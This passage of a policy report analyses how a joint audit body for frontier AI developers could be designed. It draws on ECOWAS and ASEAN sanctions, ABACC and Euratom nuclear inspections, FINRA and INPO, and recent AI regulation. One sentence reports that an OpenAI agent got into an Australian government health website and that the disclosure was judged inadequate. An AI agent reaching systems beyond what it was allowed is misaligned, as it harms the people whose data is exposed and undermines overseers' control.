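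Mali and Niger faced the harshest measures. ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali in January 2022, halted most trade and froze state assets, then lifted these sanctions in July. It imposed similar sanctions on Niger in 2023 and gave the new rulers a week to restore the elected president. After the ultimatum expired on 6 August, ECOWAS authorised military intervention but never sent troops.

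None of the three military governments gave up power. They founded the Alliance of Sahel States in September 2023 and announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS. ECOWAS lifted its sanctions on Niger the following month, but the withdrawal still took effect on 29 January 2025.

Everyone can see a coup, so detection was certain and the penalty only had to exceed the gain to deter one. But the rulers gained power, while traders and households bore much of the cost of the closed borders. Companies can have a milder version of this problem, because a manager whose career depends on a launch may gain from a breach while shareholders pay the fine. A membership contract could therefore require companies to withhold bonuses from the managers responsible.

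Leaving ECOWAS also harmed the three countries less than their membership might suggest. They stayed in the eight-country currency union that uses the CFA franc, and they left together, which gave each of them two allies. They could still make separate deals with their neighbours. In December 2024 Niger accused Nigeria of trying to destabilise it, but in 2025 it turned to Nigeria for fuel, according to Ejime. Similarly, if several developers left a joint body together, they could set up a rival certificate and keep selling to the same customers.

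The withdrawals had other causes besides the sanctions. The three governments accused ECOWAS of giving in to Western influence, and they were cutting ties with France at the same time. ECOWAS also suspended Guinea after soldiers took power there in 2021, but it aimed its sanctions at the rulers and did not close the borders. Guinea stayed and is a full member again. The comparison suggests that the severity of the sanctions mattered, but Guinea also differs from the three countries in that it has its own ports and did not join the alliance.

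Since the exit, ECOWAS has had to negotiate for cooperation that its own rules used to require. Ministers from both sides met in Dakar in October 2026, in what *West Africa* (allAfrica, 2026) describes as probably their first official talks at that level. They agreed to set up working groups to prepare a cooperation agreement. The three countries are landlocked and still need their neighbours' ports (Ekanem, 2026, *Nearly 21 Months After Leaving ECOWAS, Breakaway Sahel States Agree to Negotiate*), but the ministers announced no new trade terms or date for their next meeting.

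### ASEAN's milder treatment of Myanmar

After Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, ASEAN kept the country as a member but did not get it to comply with the five-point plan of that April. The plan called for an end to the violence, dialogue among all parties, mediation by a special envoy, humanitarian aid, and a visit by the envoy to meet everyone involved.

The ASEAN charter has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. From October 2021, ASEAN excluded Myanmar's military leaders from its summits but offered the country a non-political seat. In 2023, ASEAN's leaders gave the 2026 chairmanship to the Philippines, although it would have been Myanmar's turn. Myanmar remained a member and kept its trade preferences. The fighting spread, and when ASEAN's leaders reviewed their peace plan for Myanmar in November 2022, they found little progress. Their reviews in 2023 and 2024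 were no more encouraging.

ASEAN's penalty was far too small to outweigh what Myanmar's rulers gained by not complying, so they had no reason to comply or to leave. The case does not show whether a heavier penalty would have worked, because ASEAN never tried one. Keeping Myanmar as a member did preserve some contact. ASEAN sent envoys to the country and delivered some aid through its humanitarian centre.

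Continued membership is worth more in an audit body, because a member must let auditors in. Expelling A would end that duty when the other developers had most reason to worry about A. The body could instead suspend A's vote, board seat and certificate but still require it to accept audits. Suspending the certificate matters most because customers would see that suspension, whereas a developer that lost only its seat at meetings would be in much the same position as Myanmar.

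### Meta's case for staying out

Of the large developers, Meta has given the clearest reasons for rejecting industry-wide coordination. On 15 September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg argued that competition and the risk of liability already give each company enough reason to act on safety by itself (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He expected any laboratory that neglected alignment to fall behind. He also said that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas and that other companies could do the same.

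Zuckerberg's main example was Muse, an AI agent that Meta held back for several months to make it safer. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote in a post (quoted in Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Later that month he told NBC News that each laboratory should take whatever time it needed internally, and that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right" (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

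Zuckerberg is in effect claiming that the expected penalty from customers and courts already exceeds the gain from a breach. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that leaks their files, but much less plausible for faults that nobody outside the company can see or for harm to people who are not its customers.

Meta's own legal history partly supports him. A few weeks before his post, Meta agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. That maximum is 36 times the $500 million in the main example, so liability can be large enough to matter. But the settlement came many years after the products reached the market, and an AI accident could do its damage in days.

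Staying out also reduces Meta's legal risk. On 18 September four consumers filed a complaint in San Francisco against four AI companies, alleging that the push to slow development is an agreement between competitors to restrain product improvement. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither Meta nor Microsoft, which had not publicly accepted the proposal, is a defendant. Three days before the complaint, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for regulation. If a company thinks that joining carries a 10 per cent risk of a $1 billion judgment, membership is worth $100 million less to it. A body that only audits its members should carry less of this risk than an agreement to slow down.

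Meta accepts some common commitments, such as the White House accord. It seems to object to coordination between rivals, so it might accept an audit that every company faced separately under the same law.

### How outsiders change the members' incentives

A developer outside the body can both raise the gain from a breach and lower the value of membership. Suppose a member gains $200 million by secretly skipping a month of safety tests while its rivals all observe the delay. If an outsider is selling a similar model, honest members lose more customers during the delay, and the gain from skipping it might rise to $300 million. At a detection probability of 0.4, membership must be worth $750 million to deter the breach, up from $500 million. If buyers see the outsider doing well without a certificate, the value of membership might instead fall from $500 million to $400 million. The largest expected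 penalty would then be $160 million, about half the gain.

The effect depends on how good the outsider's model is, since a model a year behind will take few customers from the leaders. Purchasing rules could reverse the effect. If large buyers required a certificate, the outsider would lose sales to the members, and membership would become more valuable.

Developers of open-weight models pose a different problem because, after release, they cannot recall copies or see how people use them. Khan points out that incident-reporting rules are written for developers who can observe their models in use, so they largely fail to cover open-weight models. Withdrawing a certificate later would not affect the copies, so any audit has to come before release.

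The joint body could test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, even if the developer was not a member. It could download the model, run its standard tests and publish the results. Customers could then compare the model with those of members. Such tests would not reveal how the developer trained the model, how well it protects its systems or what it has not yet released.

Chinese developers have shown some interest in common standards. Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, though none is among the 12 companies with safety policies in METR's 2025 surveys. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. But Chinese companies would hesitate to open their records to auditors chosen mainly by American competitors, and those competitors would be just as wary of sharing security findings with them. Two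 separate bodies could use the same published tests and recognise each other's certificates, provided each could observe a sample of the other's audits.

In the United States, competition with China is also an argument against new rules. On 14 September President Trump said that China would benefit if people came to doubt AI's development, and Huang shares the view that regulation would make it harder for American companies to compete, according to Thomas. This objection is stronger against a slowdown than against an audit, which would put a frontier developer at little disadvantage unless it delayed a release. Neither the United States nor China has signed the Paris call, November's declaration on independent testing, according to BetaKit.

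### Public powers in Illinois, Europe and Australia

A government can regulate developers that refuse to join a private body, because its rules can apply to every company that sells in its territory. A company can avoid those rules only by not selling there.

| Measure | What it would require of developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent audit every year | Does not appear to be in force |
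| EU AI Act | Documents for the European Commission, and access to models for evaluation | Fines possible since 2 August 2026, but none appears to be public |
| Australian AI Standards | Independent evaluation, security controls and rapid reporting of incidents | Plan announced on 10 November 2026, with no draft bill |

None of these measures requires a developer to join a joint body, but each could make membership more valuable. If Illinois accepted the body's auditors, for example, a member could satisfy both the state and the body with one annual audit. A developer that left would have to find and pay for another auditor.

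OpenAI proposes a federal law that would build on SB 315 and similar state laws but override state rules on the same risks, including the Illinois duty. Khan warns that if Congress overrides the states before the federal system is ready, developers could for a time face neither state nor federal rules.

State fines may also be too small to deter violations. California's law on safety frameworks allows at most $1 million for each violation. If the probability of detection is 0.4, that deters only violations that would gain a developer up to $400,000. A state audit could still uncover facts that customers, insurers or private plaintiffs act on.

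The EU can impose much larger fines. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to give access for an evaluation. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the market. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. In the main example, a fine of $500 million would be enough to deter a breach if the Commission had a 40 per cent chance of detecting it. If the company earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, it would be unlikely to give up $10 billion of annual sales there to avoid the risk of a fine.

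Australia's proposed rules would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet said which models the rules would cover, when the duties would start, how large the penalties would be or whether directors could face them personally. It announced the plan on the day it published recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate.

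The review also recommended that Australia explore limits on how regulators may use information that a company discloses about its own incidents. Similar limits could help a joint body. If a company that hides an accident faces a 40% chance of a $500 million penalty, it has reason to report the accident whenever reporting costs less than $200 million, the expected penalty. Any penalty reduction for self-reporting should apply only to accidents. Otherwise, a company would have reason to break a rule deliberately whenever it could report itself and pay less than it had gained.

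### An evaluator that cannot block a release

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the most capable models would need an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and would remain liable for severe harm. Khan argues that such an evaluator does not really control release, and compares it to a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule.

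With these powers, CAISI could be very good at finding faults and still have little effect on what developers do. Suppose it detects a dangerous fault with probability 0.9, and publishing the finding costs the developer $100 million, so the expected loss is $90 million. If releasing the model on time is worth $200 million, the developer will release it and publish the bad result.

Deadlines weaken the requirement further, because a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI did not finish in time. If CAISI could complete eight evaluations in a quarter and developers submitted 12 models, developers could release four without a finished evaluation. A developer with a doubtful model would have a reason to submit it when CAISI was busiest. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan doubts that this would pay for enough scarce experts and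 secure computing. She suggests giving CAISI a short extension when it misses a deadline, instead of automatically permitting release.

By contrast, the federal agency that Amodei has called for could block a model that failed its tests or reverse its deployment. Blocking a dangerous model removes most of the gain from releasing it, so the government would not need a penalty large enough to outweigh that gain. But a mistaken block could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and a government could use the power against a company it disliked. Khan accepts that OpenAI's design serves a legitimate purpose by keeping a single official from deciding what a company may publish. For catastrophic risks, though, she thinks the blueprint's weakest point is that it includes no power to stop a release, because neither disclosure nor later liability would prevent the harm.

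## Two regional nuclear inspectorates, ABACC and Euratom

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s, and nuclear operators in what is now the European Union have accepted outside inspectors for more than sixty years. Inspectors in both systems check that uranium and plutonium are used only as declared, a task specialists call safeguards. The inspections are routine, the plants contain valuable commercial secrets, and in South America the inspectors come from the rival country's nuclear industry.

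### Two commissioners from each country

The foreign ministers of Argentina and Brazil signed the founding treaty in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991). The treaty created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Its governing commission has two members from each country, so neither country can form a majority without a vote from the other. The commission supervises the secretariat and appoints the inspectors that each country nominates.

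The secretariat has six Argentine and six Brazilian officers, plus 11 support staff, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The secretary and deputy secretary swap posts every year. This is a simple protection against softened reports, because a secretary who hid an awkward finding would hand the files to a colleague from the other country within a year.

ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry, and the secretariat calls them in for particular missions rather than employing them full-time. At the end of 2024 ABACC had 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors, of whom 27 Brazilians and 28 Argentines had been used during the year. This resembles secondment, but an Argentine engineer has no future job at a Brazilian plant to protect, and so has less reason to be lenient.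 The engineer might instead be too harsh, although the fact that Brazilians will soon inspect Argentine plants may discourage this.

| ABACC's work in 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Checks of a plant's whole inventory | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Visits to verify a plant's design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
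| Days of inspectors' work | 156 | 387 | 543 |

The first three kinds of inspection add up to 112. Brazil had half as many facilities as Argentina but took up about two and a half times as much of the inspectors' time. One reason was the transfer of used fuel to dry storage at the Angra 2 reactor, which kept inspectors there almost continuously from April to September. ABACC gives two figures for the resulting rise in total inspection effort, nearly 40 per cent and 60 per cent, so the size of the rise is uncertain. In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections with 98 inspectors, according to its website.

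Members have evidently had equal votes without receiving equal numbers of inspections. A joint body for AI could similarly give each developer one vote and spend most of its auditors' time on the developer with the most powerful models.

Much of ABACC's work is accounting for nuclear material. Operators report what they hold and every change in it, and inspectors check those reports by weighing, measuring and sampling the material. In 2024 inspectors made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments, applied 1,265 seals and took 49 samples of nuclear material for laboratory analysis. They also took 56 environmental samples, which can contain particles of undeclared uranium. The secretariat found no evidence that Argentina or Brazil had broken the treaty.

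### The four-party agreement

On 13 December 1991, five months after creating ABACC, Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement with ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections around the world. The agreement entered into force in March 1994. In Article 1, the two countries accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their nuclear activities.

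The IAEA draws its own conclusions but coordinates its visits with ABACC to avoid duplicating work. The two agencies inspect together, audit operators' records with shared software, and use many of the same cameras and measuring systems. Representatives of the four parties still meet regularly, most recently in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026.

Sharing equipment saves money but makes the two inspectorates' findings less independent. Suppose each inspectorate has a 20% chance of missing a diversion of material. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If half of each inspectorate's misses come from faults in shared equipment, that chance rises to about 11%. A joint audit body that asked a second evaluator to repeat some of its tests would have the same reason to insist on separate tools.

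The IAEA can still act if the four commissioners cannot agree. Its board can report a country to the United Nations Security Council when inspectors cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. The two Brazilian commissioners might be able to block a finding against Brazil inside ABACC, but they have no vote on the IAEA's conclusions.

### The covered centrifuges at Resende

The hardest test of secrecy came at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, where the state company INB enriches uranium for reactor fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The plant uses centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that the Brazilian navy developed. Their design could help a competitor build better machines or another country build a weapon.

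Brazil put panels around the centrifuges. The IAEA wanted to see more than Brazil would show, and the disagreement became public in 2004, before the plant started production. They reached a compromise late that year. The full inspection procedure is confidential, so outsiders know it only in outline:

- Inspectors could examine the pipes and valves leading to and from the centrifuges, weigh the cylinders of uranium gas, take samples and use cameras and seals.
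- They could not see the centrifuges themselves, which stayed behind the panels.

ABACC approved a safeguards approach for the Resende plant, as it did for enrichment sites at Aramar in Brazil and Pilcaniyeu in Argentina. Its position was delicate because the inspectors it sends to Resende work for the nuclear industry of Argentina, the neighbour with the most use for Brazil's secret enrichment technology. But Argentina had its own enrichment technology to protect at Pilcaniyeu. Each country could expect the limits it demanded on inspections at home to apply to its own inspectors in the other country, so neither had much reason to demand too many.

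Inspectors can learn a lot about a centrifuge plant from what goes in and what comes out. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and separates it into fuel at 4 per cent and waste at 0.3 per cent. It should produce about 111 kg of fuel and 889 kg of waste. The 7.11 kg of uranium-235 in the feed should reappear as 4.44 kg in the fuel and 2.67 kg in the waste.

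If the operator secretly removed 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 90 per cent, the total weight would fall short by just 0.1 per cent, which an inspector who only weighed the material might overlook. But that kilogram would contain 0.9 kg of uranium-235, nearly 13 per cent of the uranium-235 in the feed. An inspector who also measured the enrichment of the feed, fuel and waste would notice the loss without seeing the centrifuges.

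The calculation would miss any uranium that the operator fed in without declaring it, because the declared quantities would still balance. Inspectors guard against that with cameras, short-notice visits and the environmental samples, since particles of highly enriched uranium would be hard to explain in a plant that makes reactor fuel. Brazil could hide the machines, but inspectors still needed to see the pipes around them, because an operator might reconnect the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium.

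The compromise at Resende supports hiding a developer's training methods while auditors check the computing power going in and the models coming out. It does not support letting the developer alone decide what to hide, because Brazil had to negotiate with inspectors who could refuse to certify that they had seen enough.

### Euratom's inspectors and their right of entry

Unlike ABACC, which relies on reciprocity, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) relies on a permanent institution, the European Commission, which recruits and employs its inspectors. Their powers come from the part of the 1957 Euratom Treaty headed *Provisions for the Encouragement of Progress in the Field of Nuclear Energy*.

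Article 81 gives inspectors access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need in order to check the material. The Commission must consult a member state before an inspector's first assignment there, but not before that inspector's later visits. The state may send its own officials along, as long as they do not delay the inspection.

If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice to order it, and the president must decide within three days. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get access, and neither the operator nor its government has a vote at any stage.

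The rules also bind operators directly. A company that runs a nuclear plant must declare the plant's basic technical characteristics and keep records that account for its nuclear material. The Commission sets out the details in a regulation that the Council must approve. The current version took effect on 6 July 2025, according to the European Commission (2025). The Council can adapt the treaty's inspection procedures only by unanimous vote. Governments can therefore veto new powers for the inspectors but cannot stop a visit under existing ones. A similar division between standards and audits would suit a body of AI developers.

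Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty excludes from safeguards any material that a state is processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment. ABACC's agreement with the IAEA has no such general exemption, although it allows special procedures for material that fuels a nuclear submarine, such as the one Brazil is developing. Frontier developers also work for defence ministries, so an AI body would have to decide early whether to exempt the models used in that work from its audits. A broad exemption could let a developer avoid an audit by labelling a project as military.

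### Four sanctions in Article 83

When an operator breaks the rules, the Commission can choose from four sanctions, in order of severity:

- a warning;
- withdrawal of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
- administration of the company by an outside person or board for up to four months;
- withdrawal of some or all of its nuclear material.

None of these sanctions is a fine. The last two stop or correct the dangerous activity directly, so they can work even against an operator whose gain from a breach exceeds any fine it could pay. An operator cannot escape them by resigning, because its state is the member. Britain left Euratom in 2020, and its operators then came under a national inspectorate.

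The Commission and the state must agree on whom to appoint before a company can be put under administration, so a government could delay the appointment to protect a national company. A company can also delay a sanction by appealing, which automatically suspends it unless the Court of Justice orders immediate enforcement.

### Three forgotten boxes at Lingen

The European Commission used the third sanction in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-western Germany. *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990 relating to a procedure in application* describes how the company exported enriched uranium without noticing.

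On 8 May 1990 workers moved a pallet with two containers to remove a box of uranium pellets. They left the containers, which still held three boxes of uranium, outside near a store for empty ones. Three days later another employee was preparing 72 empty containers for the company's American parent. He saw radioactivity labels on the two that held uranium, assumed someone had forgotten to remove the labels, and replaced them with "empty" labels. A lorry took the shipment to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane carried it to Seattle. The parent company found the uranium on 15 May, during a routine radiation check at its plant in Richland, Washington.

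The boxes weighed 147 kg in total, and the uranium in them was enriched to between 2.7 and 3.95 per cent. If the whole weight was uranium oxide, they contained about 4.6 kg of uranium-235, or about 6 per cent of the 75 kg that the IAEA treats as a "significant quantity" of uranium-235 in this form. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb after further enrichment.

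The Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert material, and the seals showed that nobody had removed any on the way. But the company had broken the rules on inventory records, operating records and advance notice of exports, and it had no back-up check to catch the mistake. The Commission thought a warning too mild and put the company under administration for the full four months.

The administrators had authority only over safeguards. They could enter any office, read any document and give any instruction to managers or staff, but only to check and improve the company's internal rules on nuclear material and make sure staff followed them. An AI body could do the same with a developer whose safeguards have failed, by having an outsider run its security controls until they work and leaving sales and research to the company's managers.

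The administration ran from 21 August to 21 December, according to the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990). The company sued on 6 October. It said that it had already improved its checks, including radiation tests on empty containers, and that the Commission could simply have sent inspectors. It added that it had received more than 350 consignments of uranium since 1979 and had returned the empty containers each time without such an error.

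The Court of Justice gave more weight to the fact that the company had learned of the loss from others. On 7 December it ordered immediate enforcement, two weeks before the administration was due to end. Sixty-two days had passed since the appeal, about half of the four-month administration. The company did not oppose the administrators staying, so the delay seems to have mattered little, but a hostile company could have used the delay to escape much of the sanction. The Court's final judgment, *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), came on 21 January 1993, more than two years after the administration ended. A joint audit body would need much faster rulings on whether an appeal suspends a sanction.

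The sanction at Lingen may also have been too severe. The company told the Commission about the uranium the day after learning of it, and still received the second-heaviest sanction for an accident that hurt nobody. Other operators might have concluded that it was safer to keep quiet. Silence would have been risky for Lingen, because the American parent knew and the missing boxes would have left a gap in the next inventory. An AI developer that discovered a similar failure might be the only one who knew, so it would need a clearer reward for reporting.

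Later cases were milder. In February 2006 the Commission warned the operator of Sellafield, the British nuclear site, about its accounting and reporting, without finding that any material had gone missing (European Commission (2006)). Sellafield had four months to act and another six to prove that the changes worked, according to The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'*. The Commission repealed the decision in August 2009. In June 2021 it warned a Portuguese research centre for failing to keep reliable accounts of its material or submit complete technical information on time. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021 pursuant to Article 83* (2021) gave the centre three months to report what it had done to fix the problems.

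All three operators had kept bad records, and the Commission accused none of them of deliberate diversion. The sanctions have therefore been tested against carelessness, but it is much harder to judge how well they would deter an operator intent on cheating.

### The two bodies compared

| | ABACC | Euratom |
|---|---|---|
| Voting rule | Two commissioners from each country, so neither can outvote the other | The Commission decides on inspections and sanctions, and governments vote only on the rules |
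| Secretariat | Six officers from each country, with leaders who swap posts yearly, and part-time inspectors from industry | Permanent inspectors whom the Commission recruits |
| Binding force | A treaty between two states, which must make their operators comply | A treaty and regulations that bind operators directly |
| Right of access | Scheduled, short-notice and unannounced visits under procedures agreed for each plant | Access at all times, with a court order within three days if someone objects |
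| Sanction | The other country may suspend or end the treaty after a serious breach | A warning, loss of benefits, outside administration or withdrawal of material |

ABACC's only real sanction is too drastic for anything less than a suspected weapons programme. If an operator is careless, as the one at Lingen was, ABACC can report the problem and rely on the national authorities to correct it. Euratom can deal with small breaches itself, but it needs a court, a permanent staff and governments willing to enforce its orders on their own companies. Six AI developers could set up a body like ABACC by contract within months, but giving it Euratom's powers would require legislation.

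### Why equal votes did not stop the inspections

ABACC avoids most deadlocks because the commissioners do not vote on each visit. The secretariat follows an annual verification plan, and its procedures already provide for unannounced inspections. Equal votes would matter much more if one country wanted a special search and the other refused.

Both countries also had enrichment plants, so each could respond to obstruction by refusing inspections of its own. This reciprocity is easier to maintain between two members than among six, where it is less obvious who should retaliate against a member that obstructs an audit.

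Inspections also helped Argentina and Brazil in their dealings abroad. For years both had refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons, and foreign suppliers were increasingly reluctant to sell them technology. Because they inspected each other first, they could accept IAEA inspections on terms they had helped to write. According to latin-america.jp, the talks on the four-party agreement were the first in which they negotiated with an international body as a joint delegation. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. In terms of the earlier penalty model, access to foreign technology made membership valuable and withdrawal damaging.

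Political rapprochement probably explains more than any of these, because most of it came first. Argentina and Brazil settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Civilian presidents replaced military rulers in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The two governments issued five joint declarations on nuclear policy between 1985 and 1988, and the presidents visited each other's enrichment sites in 1987 and 1988. Reciprocal inspections began only with a further declaration in November 1990, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

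*“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025) treats ABACC as the culmination of a rapprochement between former adversaries. García Montes (2024) puts more weight on law and finds that control and trust between Argentina and Brazil rested on many binding agreements. The two accounts are compatible, because each agreement gave both countries a little more reason to sign the next. In the payoff table for two developers, the years of contact would have made each side less tempted to refuse while the other accepted, and more confident that the other would accept. ABACC then helped to keep that confidence justified.

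The inspections have since continued despite much cooler relations between Argentina and Brazil. Javier Milei publicly insulted Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva before and after becoming Argentina's president in December 2023, yet ABACC completed its inspection plan in 2024. In August 2025 the two governments jointly requested observer status for ABACC at the UN General Assembly (United Nations, *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda*, 2025). This suggests that an inspectorate can outlast the goodwill between the governments that created it, although a quarrel between presidents is far milder than an arms race.

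Frontier developers have taken some comparable early steps, such as the safety tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025. But Argentina and Brazil had five years of declarations and visits before they began to inspect each other. Developers that want a joint body within months would have to start it with much less trust.

### What AI developers could not copy

Uranium has mass, so inspectors can measure whether any is missing. At Lingen, the annual check of the plant's stock differed from its books by only about 0.1 per cent, which helped persuade the Commission that nobody had diverted anything. A thief can steal an AI model by copying its files, so an inventory would show no loss. Auditors can count AI chips instead, but the count is little guide to what a model can do. Nuclear inspectors also have an agreed unit of danger, the significant quantity, whereas AI developers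 have no agreed figure at which a model becomes dangerous.

ABACC's members, Argentina and Brazil, are states and cannot disappear through bankruptcy or the sale of their enrichment plants, whereas an AI developer can fail, merge or move its staff to a new company. The two governments can also order their operators to admit inspectors. No other country in the region was enriching uranium, so neither government risked falling behind a neighbour that refused inspections. A developer that accepts audits may lose customers to one that does not.

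The IAEA also checks both inspectorates from outside. It verifies what ABACC does, and many plants under Euratom are subject to its safeguards too, as a statement published by the Council of the European Union (2025) notes. Without the IAEA, other countries would have had to trust that Argentina and Brazil were not agreeing to overlook each other's secrets. Outsiders would have the same worry about a body run by three AI companies. A government institute could repeat a sample of that body's audits, but no institute yet has the IAEA's treaty rights or decades of experience.

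The inspectors also have a narrower task. They check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material, and other authorities handle reactor safety. An audit limited to checking whether a developer had trained an undeclared model would be fairly similar to this work. Judging whether a declared model is safe to release would require tests that safeguards inspectors have never had to develop.

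## Industries that police their own members

An association of companies cannot order its members to admit inspectors, as Argentina and Brazil could order their nuclear operators, so it needs another way to keep an offender from leaving. American stockbrokers, nuclear utilities and chemical manufacturers have all written safety or conduct rules for one another, with very different penalties for breaking them.

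| | FINRA | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Responsible Care, before outside certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Brokerage firms | Nuclear power plants | Chemical manufacturers |
| Who votes | A board with more public than industry governors | A board of utility executives | The trade association's board of company executives |
| Who checks | Permanent staff | Permanent staff, with engineers on loan from other plants | Each company assesses itself |
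| What binds members | Federal law | Insurance conditions, with a federal regulator in the background | Membership of the trade association |
| What happens to offenders | Fines, suspension or a bar from the industry | A poor rating in front of other chief executives, and dearer insurance | Advice and pressure from other members |

### FINRA and compulsory membership

FINRA replaced an older dealers' association, the NASD, in 2007. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public must belong to FINRA, so a broker that resigned to escape a penalty would lose its brokerage business.

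Industry fees fund FINRA. Its $1.3 billion budget is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Mark Thomas's *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026).

The by-laws in FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* require public governors to outnumber industry governors. FINRA lists 22 seats, with 11 for the public, ten for the industry and one for the chief executive, so public governors hold half the board, just short of a majority. The ten industry governors would need two more votes for a majority, which the chief executive and one public governor could supply. Governors elected by member firms serve three-year terms, generally no more than two in a row, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). The chair, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial,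 a brokerage that FINRA regulates. Member firms re-elected him to the board in July, according to FINRA (2026).

The SEC has final authority over FINRA's rules. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes first need public comment and SEC approval, which Thomas says often takes a few months.

FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate complaints. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. These appeals also serve a constitutional purpose, because American courts are reluctant to let a private body exercise government power unsupervised. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a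 chance to review the decision. An AI body with similar powers might therefore have to wait for its supervisor's review before shutting a developer out of the market.

### What FINRA and its predecessor missed

In the early 1990s the NASD ran the Nasdaq market, where share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths for 70 of the 100 heavily traded shares they studied. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Every dealer gained from the wide gap, so none had much reason to report the others. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had been too close to the dealers, and required it to give the public more seats on its board.

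Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in December 2008, when his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. FINRA and its predecessor, the NASD, had regularly examined his brokerage, which was a member. But the fraud was in his investment advice business, over which FINRA had no authority. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's board found that examiners had still come across facts they should have pursued, and FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers that year. An AI auditor with authority only over released models could similarly miss a danger in a model used only inside the company.

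The SEC also failed to uncover Madoff's fraud, despite several examinations and investigations. Its inspector general counted six substantive complaints about his business between 1992 and 2008. A government supervisor can therefore miss the same misconduct as the body it supervises.

More recently, FINRA has been criticized as too lenient. Brad Bennett, a former head of its enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay one every so often than to comply, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but used it on no firms in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it is not neutral, but if the label was meant to warn investors, it is hard to explain why no firm received it.

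Public governors may also be less independent than their title suggests. The *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, points out that the committee that nominates these governors may have equal numbers of public and industry members, so one public member who shares the industry's outlook could give the industry control of the nominations. In 2017 PIABA charged that governors in public seats had ties to the financial industry, and InvestmentNews' *Finra needs to get serious about its pledge to protect investors* (2017) noted that this was not the first such complaint.

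### Nuclear utilities as hostages of each other

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of the year, the American utilities with nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They did so mainly because another accident anywhere could have led the public and the government to close every plant, including the safe ones. The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 study, *Hostages of Each Other*, from this motive.

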